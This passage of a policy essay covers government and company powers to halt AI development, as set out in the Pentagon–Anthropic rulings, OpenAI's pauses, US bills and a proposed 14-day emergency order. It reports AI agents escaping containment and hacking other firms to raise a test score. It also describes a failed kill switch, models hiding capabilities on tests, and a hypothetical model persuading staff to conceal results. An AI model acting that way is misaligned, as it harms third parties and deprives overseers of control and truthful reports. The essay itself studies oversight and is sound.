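The second step is the strongest. Lin had relied on evidence that installed models do not change, and the majority was right that an army can't use the same model forever. But every developer shapes its models in training. If that counts as manipulation, the law could cover any AI company, and which one to exclude would depend almost entirely on the secretary's judgment.

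Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson made a related objection in dissent. She read "manipulate" alongside the law's other verbs, such as "sabotage", and thought it meant deliberate deception. Anthropic had stated its limits openly. She warned that the company that replaced Anthropic would know it could get the same label for refusing a demand. Kevin Frazier also criticised the majority in the legal publication Lawfare for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words pointed to a different kind of threat (*Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, 2026).

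The third step is the least convincing. Hegseth, who considered the company's objections, had already announced on 27 February that "this decision is final". A hearing before someone who has publicly made up his mind is a poor substitute for an earlier one. The Pentagon had also spent months negotiating, so it is hard to see why a few more weeks would have been dangerous.

The two rulings conflict only in part, because they apply different laws, and the appeals court wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the older law. The courts disagree about why the government acted. Together, the rulings let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them, but Lin's judgment stopped it from cutting Anthropic off from the rest of the government and from contractors' unrelated business. Anthropic says the label has cost it billions of dollars.

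Hegseth treated the September decision as a complete victory, posting "Confirmed: @AnthropicAI = Supply Chain Risk" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). His spokesman said the decision "completely validates" the Pentagon's position.

Even so, the case went better for outsiders than the secret approval of telephone surveillance in 2006, when the court heard only the government. Anthropic's lawyers could read the government's reasons and answer them, and the claim about backdoors failed. But Anthropic could afford a long fight in two courts, and a small supplier with the same objections might have signed instead.

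On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not announced a decision on the request by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the court would probably grant it, since it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

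## AI since July 2026: company pauses, a voluntary accord and rival bills

The Pentagon and Anthropic were fighting over how the military could use a finished model. From July 2026 the main question became who could stop a company from training a new one. In the United States, that decision was still mostly up to the company itself in early December.

On 21 July OpenAI revealed that some of its AI agents, which carry out long tasks, had escaped from a locked test environment and reached the open internet. Acting on their own, they had broken into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to improve their score on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally".

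### The employees' letter

A week later, 1,134 people working at AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to create tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. Amodei signed the statement, and OpenAI endorsed it as a company. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reported that the count had passed 1,200 by the next day.

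The 2023 letter had asked laboratories to stop at once, and none did. This one asked only for a way to slow down if necessary, so signing it required very little of the companies. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces a decent argument for asking early even so: companies and governments that have not laid the groundwork will be unable to coordinate later, or will have to do it by much worse means. For instance, a company that agreed to slow down would want a way to check that its rivals had done the same, which would take more than a week to develop.

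Axios describes the companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma, since each might prefer a general slowdown but would gain little by stopping alone. Szilard's pact among physicists failed in 1939 for a similar reason, when one laboratory in Paris refused to join. The employees wanted to bring in the government. The most literal response in Congress is the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act. According to the Office of Congressman Whitesides, it would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing office in the Commerce Department, track how far AI systems are doing AI research themselves. The results would provide evidence for a decision to slow down, but the bill doesn't settle who would make that decision.

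### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the fullest account of the first pause. Right after the July break-in, OpenAI stopped its most capable models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then let the work resume gradually. On 7 August it concluded that an unreleased model, Astra, might have "Critical" hacking ability under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's own policy. It also stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. Axios reported that Altman said in July that the break-in had forced OpenAI to pause training, but the company did not publish a detailed account until 18 August, apparently after the two weeks had ended. Its largest planned training run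 stayed on hold.

OpenAI had promised in the framework to pause development at the "Critical" threshold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that this was the company's first such pause for safety. OpenAI kept an expensive promise that no law had forced it to make, but it also wrote the rule, judged whether the model had reached the threshold and decided when to resume. It said it "intended" to involve outside organisations and would revise the framework.

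One of the new internal rules looks sensible. When automated monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Doubt therefore leads to a pause, the reverse of how the Atomic Energy Commission treated doubts about Fermi 1. OpenAI said the monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitors. Anthropic said at the time that it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

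In early September, Altman told his staff that OpenAI might try to arrange a joint voluntary pause with its rivals. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, was unimpressed and pointed out that OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new customers for its $200 subscription. Such a shortage gives a company a commercial reason to train less. This doesn't show that the safety concern was a pretext, and the August measures had made the shortage worse. But outsiders can't tell from a pause alone why a company paused.

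On 20 September an internal research model got out of a restricted training environment, and OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the company's kill switch also failed. Beaumont's Associated Press report, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026), quotes OpenAI as saying that training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". On 28 September OpenAI held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, but the company was not satisfied with its unauthorised behaviour. Training resumed on 1 October. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an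 order to halt.

Outsiders could check very little of this. The "we" in OpenAI's condition for resuming referred only to OpenAI, and no federal law required the company to show anyone the new safeguards first. The public knows about the escapes mainly from OpenAI, although Hugging Face could have disclosed the July break-in on its own. After Anthropic withheld its Mythos model because of the model's hacking ability, Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* objected that even if the decision was responsible, the public was "relying on the discretion of a small number of executives". The biologists of 1974 were also a small, self-selected group, but their moratorium covered a whole field, while each of OpenAI's pauses covered one company.

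### Amodei's proposals and the charge of capture

Company heads have also been asking for legislation. In a recent policy statement, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules based on what models can do, backed four California bills, and promised to develop voluntary standards with other companies in the meantime.

Amodei went further. After calling for a slowdown in September, he outlined legislation in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Companies would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators working inside their laboratories. The government could block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause, but a company with a much stronger new model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. This waiting period is the most original part of the proposal, and an inspector can verify a date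 more easily than a judgement about danger. However, two or three months may not be long enough to find a flaw that a capable model is hiding.

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. The suspicion is reasonable, as it was about Altman's call for licences in 2023, since companies that help design a test also know how to pass it. But Amodei's list includes a power to stop Anthropic's own training, which would be an odd thing to want if the company expected to control the regulator. Who writes the standards and picks the inspectors is better evidence about capture than who asked for the rule.

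By that measure, voluntary arrangements look worse than Amodei's law would. Tech Policy Press complained that AI companies helped design the White House working group that would vet their models. It also thought handing the job to intelligence officials under the industry's influence would be no improvement.

### The accord of 29 September

In mid-September Trump still opposed regulating AI, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Two weeks later he posted a two-page document signed by him and six company leaders: Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and Amodei. Amodei signed four days after an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's label against his company.

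The White House's executive order *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), released the same day, mostly changes vocabulary. Agencies must say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but the new term has the same legal meaning as the old one (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). The only consultation the order cites is a poll of Trump's social media followers. The order also gives his science adviser 60 days to draft a definition for Congress. That task could matter more than the renaming, because a statute's definition of a technology determines which systems the statute covers.

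The companies' voluntary promises are in a separate document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reported the first firm deadlines on 3 December. The six companies are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

In August, nobody outside OpenAI had to check anything, so an outside auditor would be a real change. But the auditors are due a month before the standards, so at first each may have to decide for itself what to check. They may also lack the methods. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of OpenAI's proposals for federal rules, found in June that requirements such as outside audits depend on methods of evaluation "that do not yet exist". Access is also a problem, because outside evaluators can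 usually only send a model questions and read its answers, as the Future of Life Institute (2026) noted in comments on draft European rules. Without seeing the model's internal reasoning, they may not notice that it is deliberately doing badly on a test. A company that hires its own auditor can also replace it with a more lenient one the following year.

Breaking the accord is not in itself illegal, but a company that does so may still get into trouble. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale advises clients to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to keep them consistent with what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. A congressional committee can also question a company under oath about a public promise, and the firm expects many more such questions after January.

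The White House seems to have more influence over releases than the accord suggests. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes one bill, which would require federal approval before a company releases an advanced model, as "in effect formalizing" what the administration already does. If so, part of the decision has already moved to the executive by informal agreement. Such an arrangement is quick and flexible, but no statute sets out what evidence counts or what a company can do if officials say no.

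### Three bills in Congress

Members of Congress had been trying to write such a statute since the summer. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI revealed the break-in and seven weeks after they published the draft it came from. A co-sponsor quoted in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Obernolte's office, praised it for replacing "a fifty-state patchwork" with uniform standards. Also on 23 July, Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) described a proposal by Ted Lieu to let the Department of Homeland Security order a model shut down in certain emergencies. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported on a September draft that would also have overridden state AI laws.

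By early December three proposals stood out, and none of them would override stronger state laws. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, have somebody test advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. Hashim and colleagues describe the differences:

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Senator Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
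| Who tests models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| What stands in a model's way | A government power to block it, but no binding federal safety standards | No release without approval | Government safety standards, and a commerce secretary who can block release |
| Stage | Revised bill | Introduced 3 December | Discussion draft |

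The MONITOR Act would put the burden on the company, which could not release a model until someone approved it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would have to act to stop a model, and without binding standards a company could argue that it had broken none. In September, Schiff (2026) had argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that putting independent monitors in all the companies would require legislation.

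Both bills keep the testers somewhat independent of the government, which protects companies from an official with a grudge but brings back the question of who chooses and pays the testers. The Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a post on an industry blog, reports that the revised FRONTIER Act would guarantee testers a place inside the companies. It also mentions civil penalties for near misses. If companies are penalised for the near miss itself, and not for hiding it, they will have a reason to hide the events a regulator most needs to know about.

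Of the bills, the SAFE AI Act would apply earliest in development. Its evaluators would test a model before the company used it internally, which matters because the escapes at OpenAI happened before release. CAISI could also require companies to set and keep limits on how fast capabilities grow, and to maintain a given level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended harm their models do to other people.

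Its sponsors also want an emergency power for cases of "serious and immediate danger", according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The Bureau of AI objects that this standard relies on judgement rather than measurement. Whoever holds the power would have to decide under pressure how much evidence is enough.

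The sponsors promise due process, and American courts can ordinarily review a federal agency's final order, so a company could sue over a block under any of the three bills. It is hard to predict how much protection that would give, as the two courts in Anthropic's case showed when they disagreed about why the government had acted. The president can also fire the commerce secretary at will, so a vindictive administration could use a power meant for dangerous models to stop a critic's model. People who support such a power need to address that risk, and promising that officials will be responsible is no better an answer than promising that executives will be.

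The SAFE AI Act's worst feature is its timing. The emergency power, which is the least accountable, would start almost at once, but most of the rest would take 18 months. Even if the new Congress passed the bill in its first week in January, ordinary testing would not begin until the summer of 2028. An agency needs time to hire people and write rules, but for a year and a half the regulator could halt a model without the evaluators and standards it is supposed to rely on when making that decision.

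All three bills will have to be reintroduced, because bills that Congress has not passed lapse when its term ends in early January. States are acting in the meantime. On 18 November, California's governor published recommendations for state safety standards, an immediate shutdown power and a cap on AI systems improving themselves. The governor-elect says he will work on them with the legislature.

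### Sanders declares an emergency

On 2 December Senator Bernie Sanders told the Senate that AI "is a national emergency and demands immediate and bold action from Congress". Gioino (2026) explains in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* that this changed nothing in law, because only the president can declare an emergency under the National Emergencies Act and the Senate held no vote after Sanders spoke.

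This emergency framing was unusual because Sanders wanted the legislature to decide. If Trump had responded by declaring an emergency, he would have gained the new powers.

The speech supported the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders wrote with Representative Greg Casar. The bill would pause advanced AI development, ban superintelligence and create a federal department for AI. It has sat in the Senate Commerce Committee since September. Sanders plans to reintroduce it in January, when Democrats will control both houses and he expects to lead a committee that can hold hearings.

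For supporters, the ban's great merit is that the elected legislature would make the basic choice instead of leaving it to an official's view of a test result. The libertarian magazine Reason objected in November that the bill would criminalise AI that people already use, since it also covers systems with certain "precursor" traits. Part of the difficulty is defining what to ban. A ban that applied only once superintelligence existed would come too late, so it has to cover the steps towards it. That requires a list of abilities, some of which useful models may already have. Trump's order adds to the confusion by making "super intelligence" the government's name for all AI, including spam filters.

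### What European law already allows

The European Commission already has statutory power to intervene, which it gained without needing to declare an emergency or negotiate an accord. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Act has allowed it to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale, and fine their makers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The reporting rules have not settled what companies must report. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that only the Commission can enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose AI models. The Commission interprets the "serious incidents" that companies must report as including serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model, but neither its guidelines nor the code of practice that OpenAI signed is binding. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out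 how the company meets its European and Californian duties, covers models it has released but covers those it uses internally only "in some cases".

Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Both had disclosed that AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think the Act's research exemption puts such tests outside the Commission's authority, in which case European law would not cover a model until it is on sale.

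## Safeguards for decisions made in an AI emergency

All three American bills would let someone stop a dangerous model quickly. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) criticize lawmakers for leaving unclear who could order such a shutdown, what it would switch off and when it would be justified. They also cite a September poll in which half of American adults wanted AI development to pause. A government that used this power might therefore be popular, at least at first. That is a good reason to set limits on the power beforehand, while nobody knows which company it will be used against.

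### A 14-day order

Suppose a country with a single 100-seat parliament lets its technology minister halt an AI training run for 14 days. On a Monday morning, an inspector at a company called Alder reports that a model in training got out of its restricted environment on Saturday. That afternoon, an intelligence agency tells the minister it has found what look like parts of the model on a server abroad. The agency is secretly reading that server and would lose access if the owner found out. The minister orders Alder to stop the run.

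The government has a fair reason to keep the server secret, but not the order itself. The law could set this timetable:

| Day | Who finds out or decides | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Alder stops the run. It gets the order, the reasons that are not secret and the name of the official responsible | Nothing yet |
| 1 | A court, an independent review body and the leaders of every party in parliament get all the evidence | The order, the law behind it and the day it ends |
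| 3 | A judge hears Alder, and a lawyer with a security clearance challenges the secret evidence | The time of the hearing and the names of the parties |
| 7 | The judge rules on whether the order is lawful, and the review body reports to parliament | The ruling and a summary of the secret evidence |
| 14 | The order ends unless parliament has approved it | How each member voted |
| 90 days after the order ends | The review body decides what else the government can release | A fuller account, with a date for reconsidering whatever stays secret |

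Alder and anyone else the order binds, such as the firm that rents Alder its computers, can contest it. The review body can ask the judge to lift the order, and can also tell parliament that the minister should have acted sooner. Alder's employees can bring evidence directly to the review body. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical company where some employees fear that a new system threatens national security but don't know whom to tell. A government that hears only from executives could easily miss such a warning.

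### Triggers agreed beforehand

The minister can act only because an event on a short list has happened. In this case, a model got out of the company's control, and the company could not show within 24 hours where it had gone. Parliament wrote the list in advance, whereas OpenAI itself set the threshold for its first pause.

Ackerman sets a stricter trigger for terrorism emergencies. In *The President Has Too Much Power to Make War*, Literary Hub's extract from a 2018 book, he would let a president declare an emergency only after an attack on the scale of 11 September 2001, and never because of a warning. He reasons that a successful surprise attack shows that the security services do not know who the attackers are, so a second attack may come before they find out. Similarly, if an AI model escapes, the company that failed to contain it may not know what else has gone wrong.

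Frazier (2026), in *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, warns that fear of an AI catastrophe could make it normal for officials to invoke emergency powers before any emergency has happened. That is a strong argument against triggers based on forecasts, because somebody can always forecast a disaster. But if officials must wait for thousands of deaths, as under Ackerman's rule, a halt could come too late to be useful. A list of triggers can avoid both problems by requiring that a specific event short of disaster has already happened, such as a model's escape, the theft of its weights or a failed shutdown command.

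Any list will leave something out. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, suggests a more flexible definition. Before releasing a model, a company would write out its argument that the model does not threaten national security. It might claim, for example, that the model cannot help someone without cybersecurity expertise find and exploit weaknesses in real systems. Any event that weakened a claim would count as an incident, which the company would have to report within 24 hours. This would catch some events that nobody had anticipated, although a company could limit what it had to report by making very narrow claims. The proposal applies to models already in public use, so it would have missed Alder's, but Ortega notes that companies could write the same kind of argument for models they use internally.

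China has started to fit AI into its existing general emergency system. Its Emergency Response Law sets out four phases: preparing for emergencies, watching for signs of them, responding, and rebuilding afterwards. In February 2025 a new national plan listed AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. That September a national standards committee issued guidelines that apply the four phases to generative AI, with ten categories of incident and four levels of severity.

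In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) find that Chinese AI rules still deal mainly with harmful content and ordinary security problems. They want regulators to add triggers based on what a model can do. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, had proposed a voluntary version in July 2025. A model approaching a "yellow line" would need extra protection and oversight, and one that crossed a "red line", such as making biological weapons easier to obtain, could face limits on further development or release. Zhang and colleagues would require developers to commit to such thresholds and test for them at set intervals. They compare this to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. It would help to find dangers early. The four phases describe what responders should do, but a country also needs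 rules about who can contest their actions.

Wasil and colleagues also recommend triggers for the United States, along with regular drills, a hotline staffed by AI specialists and a unit to forecast dangerous abilities. The drills may matter most, because when OpenAI's model escaped in September 2026, the company's kill switch failed. A minister's order to halt would also have failed if it had relied on the same switch.

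A company can avoid a capability trigger by not running the test that would set it off, and a model that recognises a test may hide what it can do. Officials can get around a list of triggers if it ends with a phrase like "or any other serious danger", which lets them decide what counts as an emergency. Triggers still save time during an emergency, because that question has already been settled.

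### Why American emergencies rarely end

In 1976, the US Congress tried to bring emergencies under control by passing the National Emergencies Act. POGO, a Washington watchdog group, lists the act's three main safeguards. An emergency would expire after a year unless the president renewed it. Congress could end one at any time by a majority vote in each house, without the president's signature. Congress would also regularly consider whether to end an emergency.

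In 1983 the Supreme Court took away Congress's power to end an emergency without the president. The ruling came in an immigration case, *INS v. Chadha*, after the House of Representatives voted to overrule the attorney general's decision to let Jagdish Chadha stay in the country. The Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both houses and sending it to the president. A president will usually veto a measure that ends his own emergency, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of each house. If everyone votes, 34 of the 100 senators can keep an emergency going. In 2019 both houses voted to end Trump's border emergency, and he vetoed the resolution. The House voted 248–181 to override the veto, well short of two-thirds.

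The yearly expiry does little because the president can renew the emergency alone. *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) reports that in January 2026 Trump extended the energy emergency for a year without further explanation. By February 2026, presidents had declared 91 emergencies under the Act, and more than half were still in effect, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). One, which supports sanctions on Iran, dates from the Carter administration.

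Judges often refuse to decide whether an emergency exists, because they consider the question political. Diamond points out that nearly a hundred emergency powers require only a declaration, so a judge may have no other condition to check. Where a law does set conditions, courts have been more willing to overrule the government. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down tariffs that Trump had imposed under an emergency law, because the law did not authorise them. A federal judge also blocked him from taking control of National Guard troops in Oregon, finding that his decision was "simply untethered to facts". The law imagined here would let the judge in the Alder case ask whether a model got out, whereas under a law like the Act of 1976 the judge might ask only whether the minister had declared an emergency.

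Legal Theory Blog's *Braver & Somin on Emergency Powers* (2026) summarises a chapter in which Joshua Braver and Ilya Somin say that many emergency powers have become "near-blank checks". Most reformers want to reverse the default, so that an emergency ends unless Congress votes to keep it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *ARTICLE ONE Act* (2026), a bill by the Republican Chip Roy, would end an emergency after 30 days unless Congress approved it by law, and would require the same approval every year. This respects the *Chadha* ruling because an emergency would end without Congress acting. The bill also prevents a committee from holding up the question and lets members approve only some of the powers a president wants.

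The length of a bill's time limit depends on how it counts days. The National Emergencies Reform Act of 2025, another bill in the U.S. Congress, allows 20 days on which each house is in session, which could take much longer than a month if Congress took a recess. The Brennan Center favours 30 calendar days. It also wants Congress to deal separately with the law behind most economic sanctions, because it doubts that a congressional vote would be enough to prevent abuse of those powers.

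In April Diamond expected Trump to veto any reform, and although the Democrats won both houses in November, they are far short of the two-thirds needed to override him. Congress has a better chance of limiting a new power to halt AI models, because it can put the limits in the bill that creates the power, so that a president who wants the power has to accept them.

### Expiry dates that end everything

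To carry out the minister's order, officials may instruct the computer firm to keep Alder's machines idle, demand Alder's records and sign a contract with outside testers. If the law mentions only the order, officials could argue on day 15 that the instruction, demand and contract are still valid. Section 702 surveillance continued after its law expired in 2026 for much the same reason.

Under Roy's bill, when an emergency ended, the powers used under it would stop, contracts signed under those powers would end, and unspent money would go back to its original purpose. Lawsuits and penalties that had already begun would continue, so a company could not defy an order and escape punishment by waiting for it to expire.

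The easiest way to evade a 14-day limit is to issue a second 14-day order. Roy's bill would forbid a president whose emergency had lapsed without approval to declare another over "the same circumstances" for the rest of his term. Officials might describe the old circumstances in new words, so a judge should decide whether the evidence for a second order is really new. None of these safeguards would delay action on day 0. They may end some useful work halfway through, such as the testers' examination of Alder's model, and officials would need to plan for that.

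### Rising majorities

Legislatures can also come to approve emergency powers out of habit. Israel has been under a state of emergency since 1948, and its parliament can renew it every year. Temple University's *Permanent Emergency* says renewal has become routine, even though the courts have limited some of the powers.

Ackerman's answer is to make each renewal harder than the last. A president could act alone for a week or two, a simple majority could then extend the emergency for two months, and each further extension would need more votes. If a month counts as 30 days, the Alder order would need these votes:

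| Deadline for the vote | Votes needed out of 100 | Members who can block it | If it passes, the order lasts until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 14 | 51 | 50 | Day 74 |
| Day 74 | 60 | 41 | Day 134 |
| Day 134 | 70 | 31 | Day 194 |
| Day 194, then every 60 days | 80 | 21 | Day 254, then 60 days more each time |

The rule gives control to the opposition, which has the most to fear from a government that uses an emergency against its rivals. It does not prevent panic at the start. The US Senate passed the PATRIOT Act 98–1, a margin that would have met any of these thresholds. The rule works only if fear fades while the thresholds rise. The table counts all the seats. If the law counted only the members present, a government could hold the vote when few opponents were there.

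The rule has a more serious weakness when applied to AI. Ackerman designed it for the mass detention of suspects, most of whom he expected to be innocent, so ending the emergency a little too early would usually do less harm than ending it too late. But if Alder's model is dangerous, it may be just as dangerous on day 194. By then it would take only 21 members to end the halt, and a rich company could win over 21 members much more easily than 50.

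This objection would be decisive if the emergency order were the only way to stop Alder, but the rising threshold applies only to the special power to halt a run first and justify it later, partly on secret evidence. Within six months the government should be able to apply to the ordinary regulator, with evidence that Alder can answer, or ask parliament for a new law, which needs only a simple majority. The rule would push the government back towards these ordinary procedures. A determined majority could still write the emergency power into permanent law, as the French parliament did in 2017, or repeal the thresholds if they are only in a statute, but it would have to do so openly.

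### Acting outside the law

Suppose instead that Alder's model never got out, but it persuaded several employees to hide its test results, and nobody had thought to put that on the list. One response is to broaden the list until it covers everything, but Gross (2003) offers another in *Chaos and Rules*. He doubts that any legal limit will stop officials who think the country is in danger, and he expects special powers to spread into ordinary law once the law allows them. He would therefore keep the law strict and let an official who feels compelled to break it do so openly. The public, directly or through its representatives, would then ratify the act or punish the official. Punishment might mean resignation, a lawsuit or prison, and the people harmed could receive compensation even if the public approved.

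In the Alder case, the minister would announce that the order had no legal basis, explain why it was necessary and ask parliament for protection from prosecution. Parliament's answer is deliberately left uncertain, because a minister who risks prison will probably act only in a real crisis.

Gross's model is most likely to fail where it depends on honesty. The Bush administration kept its surveillance secret and said it was legal. In 2008, after newspapers had exposed the surveillance, Congress gave legal immunity to the telephone companies that had helped. This was ratification without the prior confession that the model requires. A loyal majority might also forgive anything its own government did. And the model works best when officials can act themselves, as an interrogator can, whereas Alder could refuse to obey an order that the minister admits is illegal.

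Gross's proposal is therefore a poor substitute for a legal power to halt training, but it gives a reason not to make that power too broad. If a danger isn't on the list, a minister can still ask Alder to stop, or act without legal authority and face the consequences.

### Who checks the minister

A technology minister is usually responsible for helping the industry grow, and so may be slow to halt a national champion's training run. The Atomic Energy Commission was similarly slow to act on doubts about reactors before Congress split it up in 1974. The inspectors at Alder should therefore report to an agency that has no duty to promote AI. Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, notes that the American testing centre has been renamed twice but is still inside the Commerce Department, whose main job is to promote American business. All three bills would put the new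 regulator in that department too.

A separate agency can adopt the industry's outlook if it hires the same people, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did. An intelligence agency may instead overrate its own secret source. Neither the ministry nor the intelligence agency should make the final judgment on whether the evidence is good. Sharing the evidence between them might take a few hours, but the minister can order the halt in the meantime.

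The review body needs members the minister cannot dismiss. The American board that oversaw surveillance lost its quorum in 2025 when the administration dismissed three members. The law could give reviewers long, staggered terms, allow removal only for misconduct proved in court, and keep members in office until their successors arrive. The last rule matters because a government can disable a board by leaving seats empty.

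American courts may not let Congress give reviewers in the executive branch strong protection from dismissal. Congress could instead put the reviewers in its own branch, as it did with the Government Accountability Office, whose head serves a fifteen-year term and does not answer to the president. Such a body could investigate and publish its findings but not overrule the executive, so a court or Congress would have to act on them.

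Reviewers also need to see the original evidence. Wasil and colleagues propose auditors who work inside AI companies, like the government inspectors who work full-time at American nuclear plants. If the review body already has an auditor at Alder, it can read the machine's logs on the first day instead of relying on a summary from the minister. The main danger is that auditors who spend years at one company come to share its views. Rotating them regularly would reduce that risk.

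### Contesting secret evidence

Alder cannot answer evidence it is not allowed to see, so on day 3 a lawyer with a security clearance argues against the government in a closed hearing. The lawyer might ask how the agency knows that the files came from Alder, or whether they could be parts of an older model that anyone can download. Nobody asked such questions when an American court approved the bulk collection of telephone records in 2006. American judges can still choose to proceed without an advocate, but in the Alder case one attends automatically, and the court keeps several cleared lawyers on call to avoid delay.

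Britain has used such lawyers for years, and their main weakness there is that they can hardly speak to the person whose interests they represent once they have seen the secret material. An engineer at Alder might recognise the files, but the lawyer may not describe them. In 2009 Britain's highest court ruled that people under control orders, which restricted terrorism suspects who had not been convicted, must be told enough about the case against them to instruct their advocate. Alder should have the same right. If the government will not give Alder even an outline of a piece of evidence, the judge should ignore that evidence.

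The public summary on day 7 could read: "A model left its restricted environment on Saturday. The government has secret evidence, which it considers probably correct, that copies exist elsewhere." This omits the server and how the agency reads it, but puts the officials' claim and level of confidence on record with a date, so anyone can check if they later say they were certain all along. A ministry will tend to write something vaguer, such as "serious security concerns", so the review body should approve the wording. It should also ask what specific harm each omission would prevent, since the real reason for secrecy has often been to avoid embarrassment.

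The judge should be able to end the order as well as criticise it. The Pentagon gave Anthropic its hearing only after the secretary had announced that his decision was final, and by then a promise to reconsider is worth little. A hearing on day 3 leaves Alder's lawyers little time to prepare, but the judge can hear the case again if the order is renewed.

The government should also pay compensation for wrongful orders. Ackerman proposed that it pay every innocent person detained in an emergency $3,000 a week, three times a typical family's income when he wrote. A company that was careless with a dangerous model has a weaker claim than a person jailed by mistake, so Alder might receive compensation only if the judge finds that the trigger had not been met and that Alder did not cause the mistake by hiding information. If idle computers cost Alder $2 million a day and the judge lifts the order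 on day 7, the government would owe $14 million. That might make a minister hesitate when the evidence is weak, as intended. It should not make the regulator afraid to act, so the money should come from general taxation rather than the regulator's budget.

### Copies in another country

None of this applies to the server abroad. The minister can ask another government for help but cannot give it orders, and the two may never have discussed what to do. Chatham House, a British policy institute, recommends drafting agreements before a crisis and keeping them ready. Its example is an American-led amendment to cut the use of certain refrigerant gases, which was in draft for years before countries adopted a version in Kigali in 2016.

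For AI, Chatham House suggests agreeing in advance on red lines that would trigger particular responses, such as warnings about AI-designed biological weapons. It also wants emergency lines between governments, like the one Moscow and Washington set up after the Cuban missile crisis, and teams of experts drawn from national AI safety institutes. Formal talks among many countries would be too slow in an emergency, but they can give officials a shared vocabulary to use on those lines.

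Chatham House values private channels partly because they keep officials away from political pressure and scrutiny, but the rest of Alder's timetable protects that scrutiny. Two governments might secretly agree to leave a company alone or to halt a rival's work. The review body should see a record of the calls, and the later public account should at least disclose that they took place and what each side promised to do.

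### When there is no time

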